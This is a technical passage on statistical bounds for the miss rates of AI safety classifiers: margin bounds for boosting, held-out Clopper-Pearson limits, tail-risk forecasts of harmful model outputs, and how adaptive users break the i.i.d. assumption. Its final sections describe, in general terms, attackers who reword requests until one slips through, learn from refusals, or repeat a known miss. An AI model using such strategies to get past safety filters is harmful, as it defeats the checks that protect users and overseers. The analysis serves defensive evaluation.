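R·( ln(2m) + ln(1/R) + 1 ) + (1/m)·ln(|H|/δ).

The constant in R is large, so the bound's faster rate makes it tighter than the 1998 bound only in big samples. For the 76,800 stumps, the bound is 26.6% with 100,000 examples, which is worse than the 1998 figure, but 0.41% with ten million, about a third of the 1998 figure.

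Reyzin and Schapire's reply to Breiman's arc-gv experiments did not satisfy Wang and colleagues. Even with stumps, arc-gv had a larger minimum margin than AdaBoost but a higher test error. Reyzin and Schapire had compared the two algorithms by average margin, but no bound at the time used the average margin. Answering Breiman required a bound that used the whole distribution of margins and was sharper than his.

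Wang and colleagues proved a margin bound based on the cut-off θ that gives the best compromise between a large θ and a small share of examples with margins below it. They call this cut-off the equilibrium margin. They compared AdaBoost and arc-gv on ten datasets, using decision stumps. Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on nine datasets but the lower test error on only one. On eight datasets, AdaBoost's equilibrium margin was at least as large as arc-gv's, with a smaller share of examples below it. AdaBoost's test error was lower on six of those eight, equal on one and higher on one. The results fit the theory, though no difference in test error was larger than one percentage point.

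Gao and Zhou, whose bound also improves on Breiman's, examined the suggestion that error depends on the average margin. They describe three voting classifiers with the same average margin but error rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 0, so the average alone cannot determine the error rate. They then proved a bound that also accounts for how much the margins vary.

The ramp argument also gives explicit numbers for votes. It requires a limit on how well a single base classifier can match coin-toss labels. Rebeschini's Oxford lecture slides, *Covering Numbers Bounds for Rademacher Complexity. Chaining*, give a limit of √( 2d·ln(em/d)/m ) for a class of VC dimension d. For a finite class, ln|H| replaces d·ln(em/d). As with the probe, the developer multiplies the limit by 2/θ and adds √( ln(1/δ)/(2m) ), and she has to fix θ before seeing the margins.

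Here are all the bounds with known constants, for δ = 0.05 and training margins that all exceed 0.5. The finite class is the set of 76,800 stumps.

| Bound | Finite class, 100,000 examples | Finite class, 10 million | d = 10, 100,000 examples | d = 10, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schapire and colleagues | 11.2% | 1.3% | 42.1% | 6.1% |
| Breiman | 26.6% | 0.41% | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 7.4% | 0.11% | 72% | 2.7% |
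| Gao and Zhou | 10.4% | 0.15% | over 100% | 5.1% |
| Ramp argument | 6.4% | 0.64% | 18.5% | 2.2% |

The order of the bounds changes from column to column, so a newer theorem isn't always better for a given sample. A developer can calculate several bounds and use the lowest if she divides δ among them.

The bound is much weaker for a real filter. Ahmed and colleagues trained their AdaBoost filter on 26,000 prompts. Suppose its rules were stumps on a grid of this kind, and set the margin cut-off at 0.1, which stumps have some chance of reaching. The ramp argument then gives a complexity term of about 60%, and the bound adds to this the share of training prompts with margins below the cut-off. The filter's measured miss rate was 7.5%.

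### AdaBoost's worst-case rate

Research after 2010 mostly aimed to find the best possible formula, leaving the constants open. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, came close for classes of VC dimension d. Write q for the share of training examples with margins of θ or less. Their bound has the form

error rate ≤ q + c·( √(q·A) + A ),

where c is an unspecified constant and A is roughly d·ln(θ²m/d)/(θ²m), with a small extra factor and a term for δ. If q is zero, only A remains, and it shrinks almost as fast as 1/m.

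Later in 2025, *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* settled the finite case. When a small poll replaces the full vote, it sometimes looks worse than the vote and sometimes better. In their 1998 proof, Schapire and colleagues counted only the differences that loosen the bound. The new proof also counts the differences that tighten it and shows that the two kinds largely cancel.

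That left AdaBoost with an infinite class of base classifiers. Mikael Møller Høgsgaard closed the gap in July 2026 in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*. If every base classifier beats chance by at least γ on the weighted examples, AdaBoost's error rate after ln(n)/γ² rounds on n examples is at most a constant times

d·ln(nγ²/d)/(nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n.

After that many rounds, every training margin exceeds γ/2, so the result follows from a new margin bound for voting classifiers with no small training margins.

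The proof of that margin bound starts from a standard device, an imaginary second sample. Older proofs make this sample as large as the first, but Høgsgaard makes it small and requires the vote to get every example in it wrong.

Suppose some vote has margins above θ on all 100,000 training examples but an error rate of at least 1%. If we draw another 500 examples, the vote gets all of them wrong with a probability of at least 0.01^500. If we then mix the two samples, any 500 of the 100,500 examples were equally likely to be the second sample, because the examples are i.i.d. There are more than 201^500 ways to choose 500 examples, so the probability that any particular 500 were the second sample is below 1/201^500. That is smaller than 0.01^500 by a factor of about 2^500.

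So a bad vote can only be likely if an enormous number of choices fit. A choice fits if some vote is wrong on all 500 examples and has margins above θ on all the others. This leaves a gap of θ between the two groups. If votes could produce such gaps in every possible pattern, they could match coin-toss labels very well. Since a weighted vote matches those labels no better than its best base classifier does, the fitting choices have a VC dimension of at most a constant times d/θ². Sauer's lemma then limits their number, and if the sample is large enough, the limit is far below 2^500. Høgsgaard credits exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5 for the idea of the proof.

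No bound for AdaBoost in terms of d, γ, n and δ can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. In 2023, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert had already constructed distributions and base learners for which AdaBoost's error rate is at least a constant times the same expression. Their result requires a small γ, a d that is large enough for that γ, and a sample size within a very wide range.

The 2026 margin bound is 0.3% for 100,000 examples and 0.005% for ten million when every constant is set to 1, d = 10 and margins are above 0.5. With margins above 0.1, the bounds are 4.6% and 0.09%, respectively.

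A company could not put these numbers in a safety case, because they assume constants of 1, which the proof does not establish. If the constants are filled in using Rebeschini's inequality, the proof as printed gives a bound of 2.1% for ten million examples with margins above 0.5, about 400 times the figure with constants of 1. For 100,000 examples, the bound is more than 100%. A more careful calculation would lower both bounds. For now, the formula only indicates how the guarantee improves with more data or larger margins, and roughly what order of magnitude it might eventually reach. The lower bound also has unspecified constants, and it concerns distributions built to make AdaBoost fail, which a company's labelled requests may not resemble.

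### Other algorithms and specific rules

A developer could get a smaller bound by changing the algorithm. In *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, Larsen and Ritzert (2022) run a variant of AdaBoost on many overlapping parts of the sample and combine the resulting classifiers by majority vote. This removes the factor ln(nγ²/d), and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the result by more than a constant factor. Høgsgaard and Larsen get the same rate with only three AdaBoost runs on separate samples, but they bound the average error rate over many possible samples, which is a weaker guarantee than one that holds with 95% confidence. In the examples above the logarithm is only between about 5 and 12, so the constants could easily cancel the gain from removing it.

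The choice of base classifiers can matter more than their VC dimension suggests. The general formulas assume the worst class with a given d, and stumps are not the worst. da Cunha and colleagues replace d/γ² with the number of examples a class can fit, under every possible labelling, while keeping an edge of γ over chance. For stumps on k features, when k is at most 1/γ², this number grows as √k/γ, apart from logarithmic factors. On a 384-number embedding, this covers edges of up to about 0.05. In that range, halving the edge roughly doubles the number of examples needed, while the general formula would quadruple it. Keyword filters have small edges, so they benefit from this improvement, but the constants are again unknown.

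### Mislabelled examples

The fastest rates all assume that no training example, or almost none, has a small margin. This is unlikely with harm labels, because labellers must often use their judgement to decide whether a request about lock-picking or drug interactions is harmful, and over thousands of requests they will disagree and make mistakes.

Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong. If the filter classifies those requests correctly, it contradicts their labels, so their margins are negative. If AdaBoost keeps running, it gives these examples more and more weight until new rules fit them, which can reduce the other margins. Schapire and colleagues found that boosting raised small margins by making "significant reductions" in those that were already large.

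The condition often fails on ordinary benchmarks as well. After 500 rounds with stumps, the smallest training margin was negative on eight of the ten datasets that Wang and colleagues used.

A small share of examples with low margins can raise the bound considerably. With the 76,800 stumps, ten million examples and all margins above 0.5, Gao and Zhou's bound is 0.15%. If 2% of the examples have margins of 0.5 or less, it rises to 2.8%. With 100,000 examples, the same change raises it from 10.4% to 17.6%.

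If 2% of the labels are wrong, more data from the same labelling process cannot bring the bound below 2%. The theorem limits how often the filter disagrees with the labels, and a filter that made no mistakes would still disagree with the 2% that are wrong.

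## What held-out requests estimate, and what their margins add

A developer can avoid the margin bound's complexity term by setting some labelled requests aside, finishing the classifier without them, and then counting its errors on them. If the classifier makes no errors on 10,000 held-out requests, its error rate under D is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. This test works for any classifier, including a fine-tuned language model, and the tester doesn't need to see its weights.

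### Counting the errors of a finished classifier

A finished classifier with a fixed threshold has some unknown error rate p under D. Each held-out request is then like one toss of a coin that lands on "error" with probability p. For n independent requests, the number of errors follows the binomial distribution:

Pr[k errors or fewer] = Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j)·p^j·(1 - p)^(n-j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j requests out of n. The VC dimension does not appear, because there is only one classifier to check.

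Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) derives a test-set bound from this. If the classifier makes k errors on the test set, the bound is the largest error rate p at which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least δ. At any higher error rate, the probability of so few errors would be below δ. This bound is the Clopper-Pearson upper limit, named after the statisticians who published the method in 1934.

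With zero errors, the probability is simply (1 - p)^n, which is at most e^(-np). Setting e^(-np) equal to δ gives

error rate ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound for 10,000 requests with no errors is 0.03%. With five errors, the limit has to be calculated numerically and is 0.105%. At that error rate, the classifier would make 10.5 errors on average, and five or fewer only 5% of the time.

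Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula, k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), but it is very loose for low error rates. It allows for as much random variation as a fair coin would produce, and the results of a classifier that errs on one request in a thousand vary far less than that.

| Errors in 10,000 held-out requests | Observed error rate | Clopper-Pearson limit (95%) | Hoeffding limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
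| 0 | 0% | 0.030% | 1.22% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.105% | 1.27% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.63% | 1.72% |
| 500 | 5% | 5.4% | 6.2% |

The usual error bar, the mean plus or minus two standard errors, has no width when the classifier makes no errors on the held-out requests, because the estimated standard error is then zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that ordinary bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, can collapse to zero in the same way. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that standard 95% error bars contained the true value less than 95% of the time across the range it examined, while Clopper-Pearson intervals almost always contained it more than 95% of the time. Clopper-Pearson intervals are often wider than necessary, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out, but a safety claim should err toward wider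 intervals.

### Held-out and training bounds compared

Even with simple base classifiers and every margin above 0.5, the 1998 margin bound on the error rate was 42.1% for 100,000 training examples. Six held-out requests classified without an error are enough to match that bound. With ten million training examples, the bound was 6.1%, and matching it takes 48 held-out requests without an error.

Langford made a similar comparison on eight real datasets of 145 to 1,428 examples, using support vector machines, which are classifiers designed to have large margins. He trained on 70% of each dataset and computed a test-set bound from the other 30%. He also computed a newer kind of margin bound, which applies to a slightly randomised version of the classifier. This bound was tight enough to be informative, but "still not competitive with the test set bounds", even when he used all the data for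 it.

A classifier can't learn from the requests held out to test it, and Langford warns that this loss is severe for some learning problems. In another of his experiments, with decision trees, a training-set bound based on how briefly the classifier can be described was sometimes tighter than the test-set bound on the smaller datasets. A developer might face this trade-off for a new kind of attack with only a few dozen known examples. With tens of thousands of labelled requests, holding some back is clearly the better choice.

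The order of the steps matters more than the formula. Langford describes the test as a game in which a learner commits to a classifier before a verifier draws the test examples. A company could do this by giving an outside auditor the finished classifier before the auditor collects any requests.

### When the held-out sample helps to choose

The binomial argument fails if the developer uses the held-out sample to make decisions about the classifier. The error bound must then include a complexity term again, though usually a much smaller one than for training.

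**Choosing the threshold.** Suppose a developer looks at the scores of her held-out requests before she decides where to set the threshold. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality covers every possible threshold at once. With probability at least 1 - δ, the observed share of scores below a threshold differs from the true share by at most

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

for all thresholds simultaneously. With 10,000 requests that is 1.36 percentage points, exactly what Hoeffding's inequality gives for a two-sided interval at a single threshold. Choosing among thresholds costs so little because they form a very simple class. No threshold can block the lower-scoring of two requests and let the higher-scoring one through, so the class has a VC dimension of 1.

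An allowance of 1.36 points is too large to certify an error rate of 0.05%. The developer can get a tighter bound by deciding in advance on a rule for choosing the threshold. For example, she could set it at the lowest score among n held-out harmful requests, so that the classifier blocks them all. If this threshold had a true miss rate above ε, then none of the n requests came from the lowest-scoring fraction ε of harmful requests, which has a probability of at most (1 - ε)^n. So the zero-error bound still holds, even though she used the same sample to choose the threshold. If the rule instead allows a fixed number of misses, the Clopper-Pearson limit for that number holds.

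This rule uses only harmful requests, so the held-out harmless requests have not been used and can give an ordinary bound on false alarms. Conversely, Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds by the refusal rate on WildChat, which left their red-team exchanges available for measuring misses.

If the developer tests k finished classifiers on the same sample and keeps the best, she can set each one's error limit with a failure probability of δ/k. By the union bound, the chance that any of the k limits fails is then at most δ. For a classifier with no errors, the bound becomes ln(k/δ)/n. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each probe. Choosing among 100 versions on 10,000 held-out requests would raise the zero-error bound from 0.030% to 0.076%, and choosing among a million would raise it to 0.17%. A developer can also treat 100 candidate thresholds as 100 classifiers, which gives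 a much tighter bound than the 1.36 points above when error rates are low.

Cunningham and colleagues made such a choice when they combined pairs of classifiers by taking a weighted average of their scores. For each pair, they picked the weight that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges. If they had compared 101 weights, a union bound would replace the 3.0 in the zero-error formula with 7.6. But the tuning probably made little difference to their best result, a probe combined with a small language model. They report that equal weights, which can be chosen without test data, did nearly as well.

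The union bound requires the developer to list the k classifiers before she sees any results. In practice she is likely to test one version, change it in response to the result, and test again on the same sample. Each later version then depends on the sample through the earlier results.

Accuracy on held-out requests can be misleading if the same requests were used to build the classifier. As an extreme example, suppose a developer writes 1,000 classifiers that label requests at random, and tests them all on the same 10,000 held-out requests, half of them harmful. She reverses the labels of every classifier that got less than half right, then combines all 1,000 in a majority vote. The vote gets about 60% of the held-out requests right, but only about 50% of new ones.

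If she follows a fixed procedure and learns only whether each version passed, 20 rounds can lead to at most 2^20 different classifiers, or about a million. The zero-error bound is then 0.17%, the same as for a million classifiers listed in advance. If she learns the exact number of errors each time, there are 10,001 possible results per round, and the bound after 20 rounds is about 1.9%. Revealing less about each test therefore lets her reuse the sample for more rounds. Adaptive data analysis, the field that studies this problem, has methods that allow far more reuse, such as adding a little random noise to each reported result.

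The problem is growing as AI systems do more of the development work. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) considers agents that keep testing changes to themselves on the same benchmark. For pass/fail tasks, it uses a union bound to combine Clopper-Pearson limits and judge whether a change is a real improvement.

Stopping early is another form of reuse. A developer who adds requests in batches and stops when the limit falls below her target gives herself many chances to succeed. The formulas above assume that she fixed n in advance.

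### Misses and false alarms need separate bounds

Like the margin bound, a held-out bound on the overall error rate is a poor guide to how many harmful requests a classifier misses. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that blocks nothing has an error rate of 0.01%. A random sample of 10,000 requests contains no harmful ones about 37% of the time, and the classifier then makes no errors and gets the 0.03% guarantee.

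The developer therefore has to bound the miss rate on harmful requests alone. She needs enough of these requests to show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.05%.

| Misses found | Independent harmful requests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 33,900 |

Finding 6,000 harmful requests in random traffic would require labelling about 60 million requests. Harmless requests are easy to find, so bounding the false-alarm rate takes much less labelling. For both bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each can be allowed a 2.5% chance of failing, which raises the number of harmful requests needed from 6,000 to about 7,400.

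The false-alarm rate has to be very low as well. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a classifier wrongly blocks about 1,000 out of every million requests. At most 100 of that million are harmful, so at least ten out of eleven blocked requests are harmless, even if the classifier catches every harmful one.

A single miss rate for all harmful requests may also hide a weakness, as it would have for the probe that missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks buried in long code. To be 95% confident that the miss rates for 20 kinds of attack are all below 0.05%, testers need about 12,000 examples of each kind with no misses.

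Random traffic contains so few harmful requests that developers usually write them, generate them with a language model or collect them from red-teamers. The bound then applies to the distribution that produced those examples, which may differ from what real attackers send. The examples are also often not independent, and Langford calls independence the only assumption in his results that nobody can verify.

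The 800 test prompts of Ahmed and colleagues, for instance, were variants of 100 instructions. If a classifier blocked all 800, treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 0.37% on the miss rate. A safer calculation treats each instruction as one trial and counts it as a failure if the classifier misses any of its variants. This gives an upper bound of 2.95% on the share of instructions with at least one missed variant, still assuming that the 100 instructions were independent draws.

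### Disputed labels

Wrong labels affect a held-out bound in the same way as a margin bound. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that makes no mistakes still gets an error bound of about 2.2% from 10,000 held-out requests.

Label errors distort the measured miss rate most when harmful requests are rare. Suppose again that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that the labellers recognise it but also mark 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful. Then ten of every eleven requests labelled harmful are harmless. A classifier that correctly lets those ten through and blocks the harmful one has an apparent miss rate of 91%.

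When the classifier and the labeller disagree on only a few requests, experts can re-examine each one. But checking only the disagreements makes the classifier look better than it is, because nobody re-examines a disguised attack that both classified as harmless. The experts therefore also need to check a random sample of the agreements. If they check 1,000 and find no mistakes, up to 0.3% of the agreements could still be wrong. That is ten times the 0.03% limit that 10,000 error-free requests seemed to guarantee, so the quality of the labels can limit the guarantee more than the number of requests does.

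Some requests have no agreed label even after experts discuss them. The developer could set a rule before the test, such as a majority vote of three experts, or calculate the limit twice, once counting none of the disputed decisions as errors and once counting all of them. If a classifier makes five clear errors on 10,000 requests and another 20 of its decisions are disputed, the two limits are 0.105% and 0.35%.

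Cunningham and colleagues used language models to grade responses against a list of criteria. In their red-teaming, they counted a response as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as a response from a model without safeguards. A cut-off of a quarter or three quarters would have changed the number of successful attacks, even with the same classifier.

### What the score distances add

The bounds so far use only whether the classifier was right. Each held-out request also has a score, which lies some distance from the threshold. Unlike training margins, these distances are representative of those for new requests from D.

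Developers can use margins to predict how moving the threshold would change the miss rate. Suppose 40 of 10,000 held-out harmful requests score between 0.25 and 0.30. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.30 would then increase the miss rate by about 0.4 percentage points. If the developer chose both thresholds in advance, the increase would be at most 0.52 points with 95% confidence.

Without further assumptions, the distances between scores and the threshold can't improve the binomial bound on a classifier's miss rate. Suppose two classifiers each block all 10,000 held-out harmful requests. The first blocks them all by a wide margin, and the second barely blocks 30 of them, but the bound is 0.03% for both. Now suppose 0.02% of harmful requests use a trick that always gets a score near zero from the first classifier. A sample of 10,000 contains no such request about 13.5% of the time. The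 developer would then see only wide margins, although the true miss rate is 0.02%.

To get below the binomial bound, she has to assume something about how scores become rarer towards the threshold. If many requests are 0.3 from the threshold, fewer are 0.2 away and very few are 0.1 away, she could extend the pattern to zero and estimate how rare a miss is.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

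In the nearest published method, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the behaviour of the language model itself, not the misses of a classifier. A model that refuses a harmful query nearly every time may still answer it once in a million attempts. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. Every query therefore has a degree of risk, even if the developer never sees it succeed.

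The forecast works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in an evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = -log(-log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

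The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes. When that shape is the Gumbel distribution, the plot in step 3 is nearly straight far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues assume this shape, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

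In an invented example with 1,000 evaluation queries, the ten highest scores cover roughly the range from one query in 100 to one in 1,000.

| One query in… | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | -2.6 | 0.00014% | observed |
| 1,000 | -2.2 | 0.012% | observed |
| 10,000 | -1.8 | 0.24% | forecast |
| 100,000 | -1.4 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | -1.0 | 6.6% | forecast |

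The score rises by 0.4 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in the developer's evaluation succeeded about once in 8,000 attempts, so in a deployment of a million queries she should expect the worst one to succeed about once in 15 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

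Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

They also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a cut-off, when almost none in the evaluation set did. That share is the closest equivalent of a miss rate, the share of harmful requests that score below a threshold. The forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of six. A developer could do the same for a safety classifier by fitting the line to the ten held-out harmful requests with the lowest scores. The resulting estimate would not have the guaranteed confidence level of a Clopper-Pearson limit.

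Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the model directly. The method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers common, draws samples from the altered model, and corrects for how much more likely that model was than the original to produce each answer.

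They also found that innocent rewording can greatly change the risk. For one query, they estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings. Their forecasts for unseen queries were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 queries at random, so nearly every query had versions on both sides of the split.

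### When the extrapolation fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines how the Gumbel forecast goes wrong. Some error is unavoidable because the ten highest scores vary from sample to sample. The forecast also assumes the tail is a straight line, which adds error if the tail curves. The forecast can also be far too low if the evaluation set lacks a rare and especially dangerous kind of query.

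That last problem is likely at the scales Jones and colleagues studied. If one query in 10,000 uses a certain trick, a set of 900 queries has a 91% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 90,000 almost certainly contains some. A line fitted to the ten highest scores cannot reveal a trick that none of the 900 queries used.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true maximum risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The test was hard because each forecast used only 44 prompts.

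They also tried the method on the scores of Detoxify, a classifier for toxic text, and its forecasts of the highest score were too high on average. They suspect this is because the score has a maximum, so real scores level off as they approach it while the line keeps rising. Their follow-up checks neither confirmed this nor ruled it out. The result shows that a classifier's scores need not follow a straight line, and that the error can go in either direction. It is not direct evidence about misses, because those depend on the lowest scores among harmful requests rather than the highest among all requests.

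They propose fixing this by training the model until the forecast fits. In two artificial test settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of real risk, so a developer should also check the trained model by other means.

Like the binomial bound, the forecast assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt. Their simulated attackers drew every query independently from the same prompt, without seeing how the model had answered earlier ones.

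## How adaptive users break the i.i.d. assumption

Every bound so far limits a classifier's error rate under D, the distribution that supplied the labelled examples. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, point out that training and test data stop having the same distribution when people produce the test data in response to the classifier. Their example is spammers, who design emails to get past the filter. Some users of AI models likewise want to get past a safety classifier. A classifier with an error rate of 0.1% under D can be wrong on every request from such a user, even if the theorem is correct and the developer tested the classifier properly.

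### Where the proofs use the assumption

The 1998 proof needs i.i.d. examples in only one step, where it compares shares of the training sample with probabilities under D. The other steps compare the full vote with a small random poll of the base classifiers, one request at a time. Their randomness comes from drawing the classifiers, so they hold for any request from any distribution.

Schapire and colleagues compare the sample with D using a Chernoff bound, which treats the m examples as m tosses of one coin. The examples must therefore be identically distributed, like tosses of the same coin, and independent, so that no toss affects another. For infinite classes, they use Devroye's theorem instead, which also requires i.i.d. examples.

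If deployed requests come from Q, the developer needs probabilities under Q. But her sample comes from D, and the Chernoff bound does not relate a frequency in a sample from one distribution to a probability under another.

The 2026 proof in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* uses the i.i.d. assumption in two places. It multiplies the error probabilities for the examples in the imaginary second sample, which requires independence. It also treats every way of dividing the mixed samples as equally likely, which is true only if both samples come from the same distribution. If the second sample came from Q, and Q consisted of requests in a language missing from the training sample, the language alone would show which sample each example came from, and the counting argument would give no bound.

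Held-out tests depend on the i.i.d. assumption in the same way. The formula (1 - p)^n multiplies n equal probabilities, and p is the error rate under D.

### Same distribution and independence

If each of N requests after deployment follows D, the expected number of errors is N times the error rate under D. This holds however strongly the requests depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Independence determines how far the actual number of errors is likely to be from the expected number.

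Suppose a classifier with an error rate of 0.1% receives a million requests. If they are independent draws from D, the expected number of errors is 1,000, and the actual number will usually be between about 940 and 1,060. Now suppose the million requests consist of 1,000 independent draws from D, each sent 1,000 times. The expected number is still 1,000, but errors come in blocks of 1,000, so there is a 37% chance of no errors and a 26% chance of 2,000 or more.

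Each request must still follow D after training has fixed the classifier. A user who picks requests because this classifier lets them through violates this condition, even if each of those requests also appears in D.

Adaptive behaviour can also make the labelled sample violate the i.i.d. assumption in premise 2 of the company's argument. Red-teamers, for example, choose each request based on how the classifier treated the last one. Suppose 50 red-teamers send 200 requests each and the classifier blocks all 10,000. If each red-teamer used all 200 requests to try variations of one idea, the sample may contain only 50 independent trials. The developer can then conclude only that fewer than 5.8% of such ideas would get through within 200 tries.

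Old traffic logs have a related problem if the company collected them while an earlier classifier was running, because they show how users behaved towards that classifier.

### Inside the error region

Suppose the error region of a classifier h contains at least one request, x*. Let Q be the distribution that produces x* every time. Then

error rate of h under Q = Pr_Q[x is in the error region] = 1.

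The same holds for any Q that lies wholly inside the error region. This is consistent with all the bounds, which only limit the probability that D assigns to that region. D might produce x* once in a trillion requests, or never. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) notes that an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it.

A larger sample doesn't help, because even ten million held-out requests without an error would not show that the error region is empty. They would only put an upper bound of less than 0.00003% on the error rate under D. The error region is empty only if the classifier is right on every possible request, and nobody can check them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows nearly 10⁴⁷ requests of just ten tokens. A classifier that blocks everything has no misses, but its error region contains every harmless request.

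So a guarantee on the error rate that depends only on D and holds for every Q can't be below 100%. To prove a tighter one, a developer has to limit how far Q can be from D.

### Two limits on the damage

One way to measure the difference between Q and D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of requests. The error region is one such set, so

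error rate under Q ≤ error rate under D + total variation distance.

For example, suppose a classifier has an error rate of 0.1% under D, and the company gains new customers who send 1% of all requests. The other 99% still follow D. The total variation distance is at most 1%, so the new error rate is at most 1.1%. It gets that high only if the classifier is wrong on nearly everything the new customers send. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this inequality can be very loose. Even reducing the error rate under D to zero would only lower the bound to 1%.

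The other inequality uses the ratio between the two distributions. If no request is more than w times as likely under Q as under D, then adding up the probabilities of all requests in the error region gives

error rate under Q ≤ w × error rate under D.

Suppose questions about computer security make up 5% of D, and a security firm's employees send only such questions, in the same proportions as in D. Each question is then 20 times as likely under Q as under D, so if the classifier's error rate is 0.1% under D, it is at most 2% for the firm. It reaches 2% if all the classifier's errors are on security questions. False alarms from the simplest probe of Kramár and colleagues clustered in this way.

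In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) study how badly a model can do on any group that makes up at least a share α of the data. If a group can be any set of requests, the worst error rate is the overall error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%. With an overall rate of 0.1%, the error rate is at most 5% on any group that makes up at least 2% of the data, but it could be 100% on a group that makes up 0.1%. Li and colleagues also estimate the worst case over groups defined by chosen attributes, such as prompt length. This estimate is less pessimistic, but it can leave out weaknesses unrelated to those attributes.

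If a few requests are far more common under Q than under D, w is huge and the second inequality is useless. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a version that applies the factor w only to requests whose ratio is at most w and counts all others as errors. If 3% of the security firm's requests were of kinds that rarely occur in D, and the ratio was at most 20 for the rest, the bound would be 2% + 3% = 5%.

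To bound misses, the developer can apply both inequalities to harmful requests alone, but their usefulness depends on how well she knows Q. She may know it well for a new group of customers, because she can sample their requests. An adaptive user, however, may send nothing but a request that D produces once in a billion draws, which makes the total variation distance almost 1 and w a billion.

### Four users

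How much of this matters depends on what users do. Suppose a classifier misses exactly 0.1% of the harmful requests in D, and four users can each send up to 1,000 harmful requests.

| User | Does each request follow D? | Are the requests independent? | Result of up to 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana draws from D | yes | yes | one miss expected |
| Ben retries at random | yes, averaged over many users like him | no, they share a question | at most a 63% chance of success |
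| Cleo learns from refusals | only the first | no | no limit from the bound |
| Dan copies a known miss | no | yes | 1,000 misses |

The theory describes users like Ana. The classifier misses about one of her 1,000 requests, and a bound on the miss rate under D also bounds her miss rate.

Ben wants an answer to one particular question. He rewords it at random until a version gets through, and ignores everything about the refusals except that they are refusals. If every version had an independent 0.1% chance, he would succeed within 1,000 tries with probability

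1 - 0.999^1,000 = 63%.

In that simple case, both parts of the assumption hold. The miss rate is still 0.1% per try, but the harm depends on whether Ben ever succeeds. Even a miss rate of 0.03%, the upper limit implied by 10,000 held-out requests with no misses, would give him a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the miss rate would have to be about 0.001%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent harmful requests with no misses.

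Ben's tries are not independent, because they all ask the same question, and some questions get past the classifier more easily than others. Each try can still follow D when averaged over many users like Ben. The chance of success within 1,000 tries depends on how the 0.1% error rate is spread over the questions.

| How the misses are spread | Success on the first try | Within 1,000 tries | Within 10,000 tries |
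|---|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 0.1% chance per try | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| One question in ten has a 1% chance, the rest none | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| One question in 1,000 always gets through, the rest never | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

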